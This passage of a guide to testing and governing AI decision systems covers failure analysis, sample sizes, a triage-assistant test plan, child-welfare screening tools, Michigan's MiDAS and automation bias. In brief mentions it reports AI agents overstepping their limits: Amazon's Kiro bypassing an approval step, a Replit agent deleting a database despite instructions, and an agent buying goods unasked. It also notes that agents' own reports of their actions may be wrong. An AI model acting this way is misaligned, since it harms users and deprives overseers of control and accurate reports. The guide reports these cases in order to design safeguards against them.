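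It makes sense to put the fragile model first, because nobody would notice its errors. But the products of the scores look more precise than they are. The scores are ordinal, meaning they only rank failures, so a severity of 8 isn't twice a severity of 4. Maisano, Franceschini and Antonelli (2020) point out in *dP-FMEA* that multiplying such scores doesn't produce a meaningful measure.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) illustrates the problem with two failures that both score 192. One has a severity of 3 (3 × 8 × 8) and the other a severity of 8 (8 × 3 × 8). Adding one point of severity raises the first score by 64 but the second by only 24. Quality Digest describes a newer car-industry manual that replaces the product with a priority table in which severity counts most. AI teams should likewise test any failure that could get someone killed or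 jailed, whatever its score.

Teams can also leave failures off the list. Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams analyse the use of two antibiotics. Neither team listed omitted doses, which were the most common type of failure among the relevant reports in the hospitals' own incident database (7 of 22). A team should therefore read the incident records before brainstorming. For AI systems, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) suggests also looking for changes in the documents a model searches, unclear routes for escalating problems, and failures in an agent's planning.

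### Tests in order of cost

The simplest tests to run need only documents and a few experts, while the most involved can take years. A system that fails a simple test usually isn't ready for a more involved one.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Check the target and labels | A model that predicts the wrong thing | Poor prediction of the right thing |
| Check when each input becomes available | Results that depend on information from the future | Other differences between testing and use |
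| Test at other sites and in later periods | Distribution shift | Faults in the buyer's own data feeds |
| Compare subgroups | Errors that an average conceals | Differences in groups with few cases |
| Silent trial | Local data problems and excessive alerts | How people respond to the output |
| Test people using the system | Misunderstanding and over-reliance | Whether anyone's life improves |
| Randomised trial of outcomes | Whether the system helps | Rare harms and the effects of later updates |

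*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) suggests checking an algorithm's prediction target by comparing it with a separate measure of the same thing. One child-welfare score predicts whether officials will remove a child from home, which is an imperfect proxy for harm. Researchers checked it by showing that children with high scores were also at greater risk of going to hospital with an injury. But the second measure can share the first one's flaws if both depend on the same officials or records.

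Labels need checking too. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the ChatGPT Health cases to six other models. They then examined 15 answers on which a physician had disagreed with the official labels or the automated graders. The physician's own urgency rating fell within the officially accepted range for only six. The cases were deliberately difficult, but a vendor could fairly object to failing a test because of labels doctors dispute.

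A timing test checks whether each input was available when the model made its prediction. If a model predicts on Monday who will need intensive care, it can't use a code that staff enter on Friday. Future information can also affect the scoring. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found that the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 when they stopped using the time each patient fell ill to choose which predictions to count.

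A model can perform well in external validation. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested a model from Duke Health on 205,005 emergency department visits at another health system. Its AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across four sites. By contrast, *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) used definitions that accounted for the alert threshold and timing, and found that the model did worse than its vendor had reported. Tests on later data should measure calibration as well as ranking. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* cites research in which the calibration of four clinical systems in use worsened earlier and more consistently than their ranking.

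A vendor who reports "no significant difference" between subgroups hasn't shown that they fare equally if the data are also compatible with a large difference. In the written cases, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of White patients. The difference was not significant, but the data were compatible with anything from a rate 8 percentage points lower for Black patients to one 14 points higher.

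A silent trial uses the buyer's own live data, so it can reveal problems that don't show up in stored records. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. The researchers stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them, then compared them with the actual stays. Hiding the output also makes the results easier to interpret, because once staff act on warnings, a correct warning may prevent the event it predicted and then look like a false alarm.

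Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a global review of silent trials found no formal guidelines for running them. Some of the trials used measures that weren't clinically useful. Until guidelines exist, a hospital should at least decide before the trial which results would stop the launch.

Testing a system with people can show where a failure occurs. In the chatbot study by Bean and colleagues, the models named a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations. This was well below their rate when tested alone, but roughly twice the rate at which participants named one in their final answers. Getting patients to mention every symptom and getting them to notice a correct suggestion require different fixes, and testing the model alone would not show that either is needed.

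People who use the same tool can make the same mistakes. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* reports a small randomised trial with 18 simulated scenarios. In three of them, every team that had a language model chose the wrong answer, while answers varied among the teams without one.

Evaluators have to measure outcomes to find out whether a system does any good. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. By contrast, an observational study of a dropout warning system in Wisconsin suggested little or no effect. Predicting which students will struggle evidently doesn't help them unless the support that follows works.

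*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues) reports that 70 of 86 trials had positive main results. This is encouraging, but successful trials are easier to publish, and a positive result may mean more diagnoses rather than healthier patients.

Before-and-after comparisons are cheaper than trials but harder to trust. After hospitals introduced the children's sepsis model, the share of children with sepsis who died within 30 days fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114). Chance or other changes in care could explain this fall. A trial would need about 4,000 children with sepsis in each group to reliably detect a fall of that size.

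### Extra tests for language models and agents

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so testers need to repeat each case. If a model gives dangerous advice on a case one time in five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the problem. Ten runs reduce that to about 11%.

Testers should combine repeated runs by majority vote only if the product itself does. If a model answers wrongly 20% of the time, the majority of three runs will be wrong only about 10% of the time, but a patient who asks once still faces a 20% risk.

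The next step is to reword the cases. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five models with physicians on triage questions, then changed the patient's gender or tone. GPT-4o scored 91.7% on the original wording, slightly above the physicians' 90.5%, but lost 10 points when patients described their symptoms more colourfully.

Some of the new wording may have changed the medical facts, so the researchers also separately analyzed the cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. In those cases, GPT-4o lost an average of 3.6 points and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2. Selecting cases this way guarantees that the physicians look consistent, so the results don't fairly compare them with the models. The models' losses are still worrying, but all five models are older, so a buyer would have to repeat the test on the current product.

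*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) lists other useful changes, including irrelevant details, emotional language, events told out of order and patients who contradict their clinicians. Name swaps, which researchers have used to audit hiring tools, work the same way.

Testers also need to match the format of real conversations. Fraile Navarro and colleagues described an asthma emergency to five models 25 times each and asked for either a letter from A to D or an ordinary answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 ordinary answers but never chose the letter for it. GPT-5.2 also recommended emergency care in all 25 ordinary answers but chose the letter for it only four times.

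Models can also do better on exam-style tests than in free text. When the researchers used the four emergency cases from the ChatGPT Health study, models under-triaged 17% of the time in the original exam-style format and 50% in free text. Every free-text error was advice to get care the same day, which the graders counted as less urgent than going to the emergency department now. Many answers also told the patient to check something first and go if it was abnormal. Testers should therefore use the product's own format and decide in advance how to grade advice like "see a doctor today, but call an ambulance if your lips turn blue".

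A model's stated confidence is a poor safeguard. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found 23 missed emergencies. The chatbots had rated their confidence as high in all of them, so a rule that sent only low-confidence answers to a nurse would not have caught any.

Testers should check what an agent changed in the database or account, because the agent's own report may be wrong. They should test it in an isolated copy of the system, with the same permissions it will have in real use. A test account without an engineer's permissions, for example, would not have revealed how Amazon's Kiro could bypass an approval. Long tasks also need many test runs because small error rates add up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 20 steps without an error only 82% of the time.

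### How many cases a test needs

A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence. If a system handles n independent cases without a failure, the highest true failure rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence comes from:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The value of p is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so it is about 1% with 300 cases and about 5% with 60.

Test cases have to be independent, and repeated runs or small variations of one case are not. The 64 emergency responses in the ChatGPT Health study came from just two conditions, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, so the study is good evidence that ChatGPT Health handled that asthma case badly, but it doesn't reliably show that the system missed half of all emergencies. In an extra test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke, it missed none.

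Demanding a perfect score on a small test can also reject a good system. Suppose the hospital wants to rule out a miss rate of 5% or more. Either of these tests would do so with 95% confidence:

| Test | Chance that a system with a 2% miss rate passes |
|---|---|
| No misses in 60 emergencies | 30% |
| At most 8 misses in 300 emergencies | 85% |

The larger test costs more, but it is much less likely to turn away a system that meets the requirement.

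Comparing two groups takes more cases still. Power is the chance that a test will detect a difference that really exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of positive cases needed in each group is:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and p̄ is their average. For 10% and 15%, the formula gives (0.917 + 0.392)² ÷ 0.05², or about 685. Only people with the condition count towards a miss rate, so if 5% of patients are emergencies, the hospital needs about 13,700 patients in each group. Detecting the gap between 14.3% and 17.0% in the ChatGPT Health study would take about 2,840 independent emergencies per group.

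### Regression suites

A regression suite is a set of tests that developers repeat after every change to check that old faults haven't returned. Developers should write several cases for each past failure, including some that look similar but have the opposite correct answer. Without these similar cases, a triage model could pass by calling every breathing problem an emergency.

Old failures can make efficient tests because different models often share them. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models and found 15 questions on which more than half made high-risk errors. On many of these questions, strong models also agreed on a wrong answer, so asking a second model to check the first might not have helped.

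However, a prompt that exposed a failure once often won't do so again. In *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025), workshop participants found many failures that researchers later couldn't reproduce, sometimes even on the same model. A developer should therefore record the type of failure along with the prompt, and run a case many times before calling it fixed.

A suite also becomes less informative as developers tune a model to pass it. Suppose a model fails 40 of 100 cases, and the developers adjust its instructions until it passes them all. On 100 new cases of the same types, it might still fail 30. The developers can still use the suite to check whether an old fault has returned, but it no longer gives a fair estimate of the failure rate. This can happen without cheating, because developers work on the failures they can see, and published cases may end up in training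 data.

A vendor that has seen the test cases can tune its model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem. The buyer can guard against this by keeping a second set of cases secret and replacing any that the vendor has seen. If the model does much better on the shared suite than on the secret set, the vendor has probably tuned it to the shared cases.

### A test plan for a triage assistant

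A hypothetical hospital wants an AI assistant for its urgent-care line. The assistant would ask patients about their symptoms and suggest one of four urgency levels to a nurse. It could also add patients to the emergency queue, but only with the nurse's approval. The line handles 20,000 patients every six months, including about 1,000 emergencies.

| Documented failure | Test | Pass mark | If it fails |
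|---|---|---|---|
| A care-management score predicted cost instead of illness | Two clinicians separately label 200 past patients by need, ignoring the care they received | They agree on whether it was an emergency for at least 190 | Rewrite the definitions before testing further |
| ChatGPT Health missed asthma emergencies | 300 different emergencies, five runs each | At most 8 cases missed in any run | Stop, and return the tool to the vendor |
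| ChatGPT Health over-triaged minor complaints | 300 different non-urgent cases | At most 60 rated too urgent | Return the tool to the vendor |
| A chatbot gave opposite advice on similar haemorrhage symptoms | 100 emergencies, each reworded four ways | Urgency drops in at most 3 cases | Revise, then retest with new wording |
| Chatbot users left out important symptoms | 200 volunteers act out emergencies in their own words | The assistant learns the main warning sign from at least 190 | Redesign its questions |
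| Kiro bypassed an approval step | 60 varied attempts to add a patient to the queue without a nurse's approval | None succeeds | Remove its access to the queue |
| The Epic sepsis model missed 67% of patients with sepsis | Silent trial with 1,500 emergencies | At most 60 missed | Keep the output hidden from nurses |
| COMPAS scores meant different things for women and men | Compare miss rates by sex in the silent trial | No significant difference | Find the cause before launch |
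| Kentucky judges returned to old habits after receiving risk scores | Randomly assign shifts to use the assistant or not | Emergencies reach treatment at least ten minutes sooner | Switch it off |

The hospital chose these numbers. Another hospital could reasonably choose different ones, but it should first measure how many emergencies its nurses miss now. If the nurses miss 2%, a limit of 5% for the assistant is too generous.

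The comparison by sex determines the length of the silent trial. To detect a difference between a miss rate of 3% for one sex and 6% for the other, the hospital needs about 750 emergencies in each group. If half the emergency patients are women, the trial needs 1,500 emergencies and will last nine months. Clinicians should also follow up a random sample of patients whom both the nurse and the assistant rated as non-urgent. Otherwise, the hospital might never count emergencies that both missed.

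The plan should also limit the number of attempts, even if each one uses new cases. A tool that truly misses 5% of emergencies has about a 3% chance of passing the 300-case test by luck. Its chance of passing at least once in five attempts is about 16%. The hospital allows two attempts, and its contract lets it cancel the purchase without penalty if the tool fails both.

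## Design choices, including the choice not to build

Teams can spot some problems from a description of the task alone. Doing so can save the months a hospital spends on a purchase it cancels after two failed tests. Kapoor and colleagues point out that AI is easiest to evaluate when there is a clear correct answer and the system has all the relevant information, as when software sorts requests for legal advice by area of law. Predictions of what a person will do are harder to evaluate because the outcome may not be known for years, and much of what determines it is never recorded in a database.

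### The case against predicting people's futures

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) object to predictive optimization, which they define as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and making a decision about that person based on the prediction. A college does this if it admits the applicants a model predicts will get the highest grades, but not if it admits everyone above a certain test score. Robodebt falls outside the definition because it applied a written rule.

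The researchers reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight:

| System | What it is meant to predict | What it actually predicts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Risk before trial | Rearrest or a missed court date | Release and bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Foster placement or repeated reports | Whether to investigate a family |
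| HireVue | Job performance | Success after joining a firm | Who gets an interview or job |
| EAB Navigate | Dropping out | Varies, for example graduation within four years | Which students get help |
| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Loans and their rates |
| Facebook's suicide prediction | Suicide risk | Whether someone rated the person as high risk | Whether to request a welfare check |
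| Optum ImpactPro | Medical risk | Healthcare costs | Who gets extra care |
| Velogica | Life insurance risk | Death or a lapsed policy | Whether to insure, and at what rate |

They argue that seven flaws recur in such systems:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city, which tutoring won't change.
- The proxy target may differ from what people care about.
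- The training data rarely match the people the system will judge. A lender knows who repaid only among those it lent to.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict by any method.
- When base rates differ between groups, a calibrated model can't give them equal false positive rates.
- People need a way to challenge decisions, and providing one uses up much of what automation saves.
- People adapt to the score. One proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients a reason to neglect their kidneys, because those whose kidneys failed young were more likely to get a transplant.

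Wang and colleagues found some evidence of every flaw in every system. They conclude that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers should have to justify a system before using it. Critics now have to prove harm each time. They offer 27 questions for developers to answer, and would demand more of systems that impose burdens, have severe consequences or leave people no alternative.

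The evidence is less uniform than the conclusion suggests. It was only partial or circumstantial for 34 of the 56 combinations of system and flaw, partly because vendors publish so little. Finding a flaw also doesn't show how much damage it does, since almost any measure of health or job performance is a proxy to some degree.

### Comparing a tool with current practice

Human decisions have measurable faults too, so a tool's errors mean little without a comparison to the errors people already make. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) traces this argument to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who claimed in 1954 that statistical rules predict at least as well as experts. In a later review of 136 comparisons, the rule was better by about five percentage points or more in 46%, the two were close in 48%, and the experts were substantially better in fewer than 6%.

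*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) describes evidence that judges released defendants with a predicted 75% risk of pretrial failure almost as often as those with a 48% risk. The judges tended to be too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too harsh with low-risk people facing serious ones. A model trained to copy their decisions did better than they did, probably because it copied their general approach without their inconsistency.

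Recht explains why statistical rules so often beat experts. Meehl's comparison gives both the same data, allows only a few outcomes and scores both on their average success. Under those conditions, the best prediction for a person is based on what happened to similar people, which is what a statistical rule calculates. Rules do go out of date. An expert may also notice something missing from the data, such as a regular cinemagoer's broken leg, but this has to happen often enough to change the average.

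Individual tools can still do worse than people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a study in which the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial score, had a higher false positive rate than judges.

This reply is compatible with the burden of justification, because a developer can meet that burden by showing that a tool improves on both current practice and cheaper alternatives. For example, reminders reduce missed court dates without predicting anyone's behaviour. A university could admit qualified applicants by lottery. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American officials used categories such as age and occupation, which people could understand and debate. But such categories are crude, and well-organised groups can lobby to be included.

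### Validity before fairness

Coston and colleagues argue that using an algorithm requires at least three kinds of justification. The algorithm should be valid (it predicts what its designers intend), fit the values of the people it affects, and stay reliable as conditions change. Validity comes first because it is hard to judge whether a score is fair without knowing what it measures.

One suggested check is to ask what question the team would put to an oracle, then compare that question with what the available data can answer. For a call to a child-welfare hotline, the question might be whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The records show only whether somebody reported the family again or officials removed the child. People are more likely to report poor families and families of colour than other families at the same level of risk, and the records can show removals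 only for families that officials investigated.

Past help can also lead a model to underestimate risk. If investigators found support for certain families and their children then did well, a model may learn to rate similar families as low risk. Its scores would then discourage the kind of investigation that had helped. The team should therefore ask what would happen if nobody acted, which it can't determine from past outcomes alone.

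Coston and colleagues offer these questions as an outline that still needs feedback from its intended users, but a county could work through them in a few meetings before paying for a model.

### The Allegheny and Oregon tools

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used its screening tool since August 2016. When someone reports possible neglect, the tool combines government records into a score from 1 to 20, and a hotline worker decides whether to investigate. The county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* stresses that the score supports professional judgement and does not replace it.

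Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that the tool had initially flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for "mandatory" neglect investigations. The county called the research "hypothetical" because workers could always override the tool.

Oregon had built a similar tool in 2018 and already tried to avoid some of these problems. *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022) reports that the tool used only child-welfare records and included a "fairness correction". Weeks after the Associated Press publicised the findings about Allegheny, Oregon told staff that it would stop using the tool at the end of June 2022 to reduce disparities in investigations. It switched to Structured Decision Making, a screening process that many other agencies use.

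Wang and colleagues present this as a response to the criticism of Allegheny. The timing supports their account, and a US senator had questioned the department after the story appeared. But a spokesman said officials had long been considering a change, and declined to explain the decision further, so we can't tell whether Oregon found that its own correction had failed.

Later evidence has been kinder to Allegheny. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) summarises a Stanford evaluation that the county commissioned, along with an early version of *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). Both estimated how much of the gap between Black and White children disappeared after the tool arrived:

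| Outcome | Stanford | Rittenhouse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 32%, not significant | 46% |
| Case opened | 92% | 91% |
| Removal from home | 100% within six months, not significant | 73% within three months |

The county calls the second study independent, but two of its three authors helped develop the tool. The Stanford team also couldn't separate the tool's effect from policy changes made around the same time. A randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado is stronger evidence, and it found that the gap in investigations halved.

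These results don't necessarily contradict the Carnegie Mellon research. Scores that are unequal on their own can still make workers' decisions more equal than before. However, the size of the improvement is a little surprising given the findings of *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026). In the discussion transcripts it analyzed, caseworkers ignored middling scores and seldom changed a decision to match the tool.

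More agencies will probably face Oregon's choice, because the US government now promotes these models in ACF's *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026).

### Why removing a hazard is better than warning about it

If a team decides to build, it can choose among safeguards of very different strength. Safety engineers generally prefer those that depend least on people noticing and reacting. Here is how the ranking might apply to the invented benefits office whose agent reads payslips:

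| Safeguard, strongest first | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | The agent has no power to cut a payment | Nobody restoring that power |
| Use a safer method | It uses pay for the days worked instead of an average | Payslips that show the days |
| Block the error | The database rejects a cut that has no matching payslip | A well-tested block |
| Detect the error | An alarm sounds if cuts double in a day | Someone responding in time |
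| Warn people | A notice tells staff to check the agent's work | Staff heeding it every time |

Suppose the agent proposes ten wrongful cuts a year and staff heed the warning 95% of the time. The chance that at least one cut gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the agent can't cut payments, the chance is zero. A similar warning did not prevent wrongful arrests by American police, who had been told to treat a face recognition match only as a lead.

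Removing a function to eliminate a hazard also removes the function's benefits, and the hazard may reappear elsewhere. For example, staff who lose an approved AI tool may paste clients' records into a personal chatbot account.

### What to predict and which data to exclude

More data can't make up for a bad target, as was clear when a health care algorithm predicted cost in place of illness. Allegheny's child welfare model predicts foster placement, which depends on officials' decisions, so a high score can prompt scrutiny that leads to placement. Serious injuries would measure harm more directly, but they are rare, and a model trained on them might overlook neglect that never puts a child in hospital.

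Excluding data can prevent a model from penalising people for seeking help. Liu and colleagues report the objection that public service records mostly identify poor families, because richer families can pay for private therapy. HRDAG (2023), a human rights data group, describes concerns that Allegheny's tool was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities.

Excluding such records may make the predictions less accurate, and other data may carry the same information. *Better Together?* (2025) describes a similar tool that leaves out race, ethnicity and disability. Most of the tool's predictive power comes from the household's past contact with child protection, which partly reflects whom people chose to report.

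### Help, penalties and thresholds

Robodebt's errors did so much damage because each one produced a demand for money. Allegheny also runs Hello Baby, which uses a model to find families with newborns who might benefit most from support. *AI Mismatches* (2025) notes that this model needs only moderate accuracy to be useful, while errors in the screening tool can separate a family or leave a child in danger. Support costs money, and it can't replace an investigation when a child is in immediate danger. If accepting help raised a family's risk score later, families would learn to refuse it.

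The consequences of a flag should also determine the threshold. Acting is worthwhile when a person's risk is above:

harm of acting on a wrong flag ÷ (harm of acting on a wrong flag + benefit of acting on a right one)

If a needed home visit does nine times as much good as an unnecessary one does harm, the threshold for a visit is 10%. If wrongly stopping a benefit does nine times as much harm as rightly stopping one does good, the threshold for stopping it is 90%. An agency that uses the formula has to state its values openly, but people will disagree about the weights, and data can't settle that disagreement.

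Counting the people a proposal would affect can make the choice clearer. Wang and colleagues examine a proposal to reallocate hip and knee replacements away from the patients with the highest predicted risk of death. It would have avoided 10,512 futile operations but postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, nearly four for each futile operation avoided.

A carefully chosen threshold still fails if the probabilities are wrong. In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, the rate of violent reoffending was less than a tenth of the rate in its training data, so its thresholds led courts to detain too many people.

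### When the system should decline to answer

MyInterview's software should have given no score to the applicant who answered in German. A system can refuse inputs unlike those its developers tested, such as another language, a very blurred photograph or a patient younger than anyone in the data.

Staff then have to handle the refused cases. If a system declines to score 15% of 10,000 applications, they have 1,500 to read. A vendor can also lower its error rate by having the system refuse difficult cases, so buyers should ask for both the error rate and the refusal rate for each group. Otherwise, applicants with strong accents might wait weeks longer without anyone noticing. Refusals based on a model's own confidence are unreliable, as the psychiatric chatbots showed. Staff may also mistake "no score" for "low risk".

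### Notice and appeal

People can't correct an error they don't know about. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that a glitch in Allegheny's tool produced wrong scores, and the families had no way to find out. Medical Xpress (2022) reported that Larimer County in Colorado planned to share scores with families if it adopted a similar tool, because its officials thought secrecy was unethical. Oregon did not share its scores.

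A useful notice explains the decision, the data behind it and how to challenge it. Providing these notices and handling the appeals can take a lot of staff time. Suppose software saves ten minutes on each of 10,000 decisions, or about 1,670 hours. If 5% of people appeal and each appeal takes three hours, appeals use 1,500 of those hours. An agency without enough staff for this work probably doesn't have the resources to run the system.

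Explaining a score can also help people game it. The COMPAS questionnaire for defendants included a question about whether a hungry person has a right to steal, and most people could guess the safe answer. Designers can reduce this by choosing inputs that are hard to fake.

A formal right to appeal can fail to protect people, as it did under Robodebt, which made them disprove their debts. The agency should have to prove its case, and should suspend any penalty until someone who hasn't relied on the score has reviewed the case.

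### Logs that permit reconstruction

Any high-stakes system needs a log like the one that would have settled the Workday dispute. It should record the inputs, the system version, the score, what the staff member saw and the decision. Such a log holds sensitive data, so it needs its own security and a deletion date after the deadline for appeals.

Logs often fail because they leave out something that seemed unimportant, such as a threshold change. The team can check for this by picking ten old decisions at random and asking someone who wasn't involved to reproduce them from the log. For an agent, the database or payment system should keep the log, not the agent.

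### Limits on what an agent may do unasked

The safest way to limit an agent is to withhold permissions. The agent that bought eggs unasked could not have done so without payment details. Each agent should have its own account with only the access its task requires, so that it can't inherit an engineer's permissions the way Amazon's Kiro did. Written instructions are a much weaker limit, as the Replit case suggests, where an agent deleted a database despite instructions.

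Limits make agents slower and less useful. If an agent asks permission for everything, its user may start approving requests without reading them. It is usually better to let the agent take easily undone steps without asking, and to require approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

Limits on single actions can also leave the total uncapped. An agent that may refund up to £50 at a time can still give away £100,000 in 2,000 refunds, so it needs a daily cap as well. Engineers sometimes grant extra access to fix an urgent fault and forget to withdraw it, so temporary permissions should expire automatically.

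## Human review, monitoring and the power to stop

Even a system with few permissions can influence decisions, and organisations usually rely on a person to check those decisions. Michigan's unemployment agency produced rare large-scale evidence on how well such checks work when it re-examined tens of thousands of fraud findings. It reported separately on findings a computer had made alone and findings an investigator had also handled.

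### How MiDAS found fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, went live in October 2013. *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), an opinion from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how it worked. The software compared people's benefit claims with the wages their employers reported each quarter. If an employer didn't itemise the wages by week, MiDAS spread them evenly over 13 weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual income. The agency told one plaintiff, Khadija Cole, that she had earned exactly $733.45 every week from early April to late June 2014. It demanded $4,706 and a penalty of $18,824.

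MiDAS sent each suspect a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. People had 10 days to reply online or 14 by post. Missing the deadline led to an automatic finding of fraud. Ticking certain answers, such as "I needed the money", had the same result, even if the person had denied giving false information on purpose. The software looked back six years, so some questionnaires went to old addresses or to online accounts that people no longer had a reason to check. If nobody appealed within 30 days, the agency could take tax refunds and part of the person's wages.

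A contractor had recommended automation partly because staff were "reluctant to render a determination of fraud", which they considered too punitive. The agency might have done better to ask staff about their reluctance.

### What the review found

The agency turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed:

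| Who decided the original case | Findings | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The often-quoted 93% error rate for MiDAS came from an earlier review of only some of the cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). A reversal didn't always mean that the person owed nothing. The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to commit fraud.

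The two groups of cases probably differed, so the investigators may not account for the whole gap between 85% and 44%. Many of the computer's findings rested only on a missed deadline, and the reviewers overturned every such finding. To measure what the investigators contributed, the agency would have had to send them a random selection of cases.

The 44% is more informative. In May 2017, when the agency was about halfway through reviewing the cases with staff involvement, it explained its reversals in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of the reversals, the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a quarter. Staff could also decide cases using the same if-then rules as the software. A person who applies a faulty rule to the same data will usually repeat the error.

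It was sometimes hard to tell whether anyone had reviewed a case. The agency once estimated that about 14.8% of the findings might have been automatic, but its final review attributed 64% to the computer. In Hyon Pak's case, a staff member entered some old answers and opened the file, and an automated process closed it about four hours later. Yet one employee testified that they had seen no evidence of automatic adjudication, and another swore that they had decided the case personally.

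### The settlements

In February 2017 the agency settled a federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, by agreeing to review its automated findings. By August it was refunding more than $20.8 million. A second lawsuit, *Bauserman*, sought compensation for further damage. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes people who lost homes and cars or went bankrupt. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval of a $20 million settlement, which Carr says covered about 3,000 people.

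The *Cahoo* case went less well for the plaintiffs. The judge saw strong evidence that MiDAS had denied people basic due process, but refused to let about 67,000 of them sue as a group, partly because the amount of human input varied from case to case. FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* explains that in 2023 an appeals court gave two agency supervisors immunity, noting that the remaining plaintiffs had been able to appeal before the agency took any money.

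Michigan launched a new benefits system in November 2026. *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026) reports that officials want the system to automate routine work so staff can spend more time on complex claims.

### What people do with wrong advice

Experiments can separate the effect of advice from differences between cases. In 2022 and early 2023, 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states read written cases with chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. They were right 73.0% of the time on two cases without AI. They then saw predictions from an ordinary model for three cases and from a deliberately biased one for another three. Half of them also saw an image-based explanation of each prediction.

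| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 |

The biased model hurt clinicians' performance far more than the ordinary model helped it. Explanations recovered about two points of the loss, but the data are compatible with anything from a small harm to a seven-point gain. A buyer therefore shouldn't accept an explanation screen as proof that clinicians will notice a bad prediction.

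Training doesn't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 14 points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others, after statistical adjustment. The gap was probably larger on the three cases with planted errors, since the other recommendations were unaltered.

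In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose three of five candidates to interview for each of several jobs. Four of the five were equally qualified men, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. Without AI recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. When the simulated AI recommended candidates of only one race, participants followed its recommendations about 90% of the time. Previous experience with hiring made no clear difference.

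The participants were online volunteers. The candidates were equally qualified, so following the AI didn't mean choosing someone worse, and each choice could seem reasonable even though the overall pattern was discriminatory. A recruiter who sees one shortlist at a time can't easily detect such a pattern, so somebody has to check the totals across shortlists.

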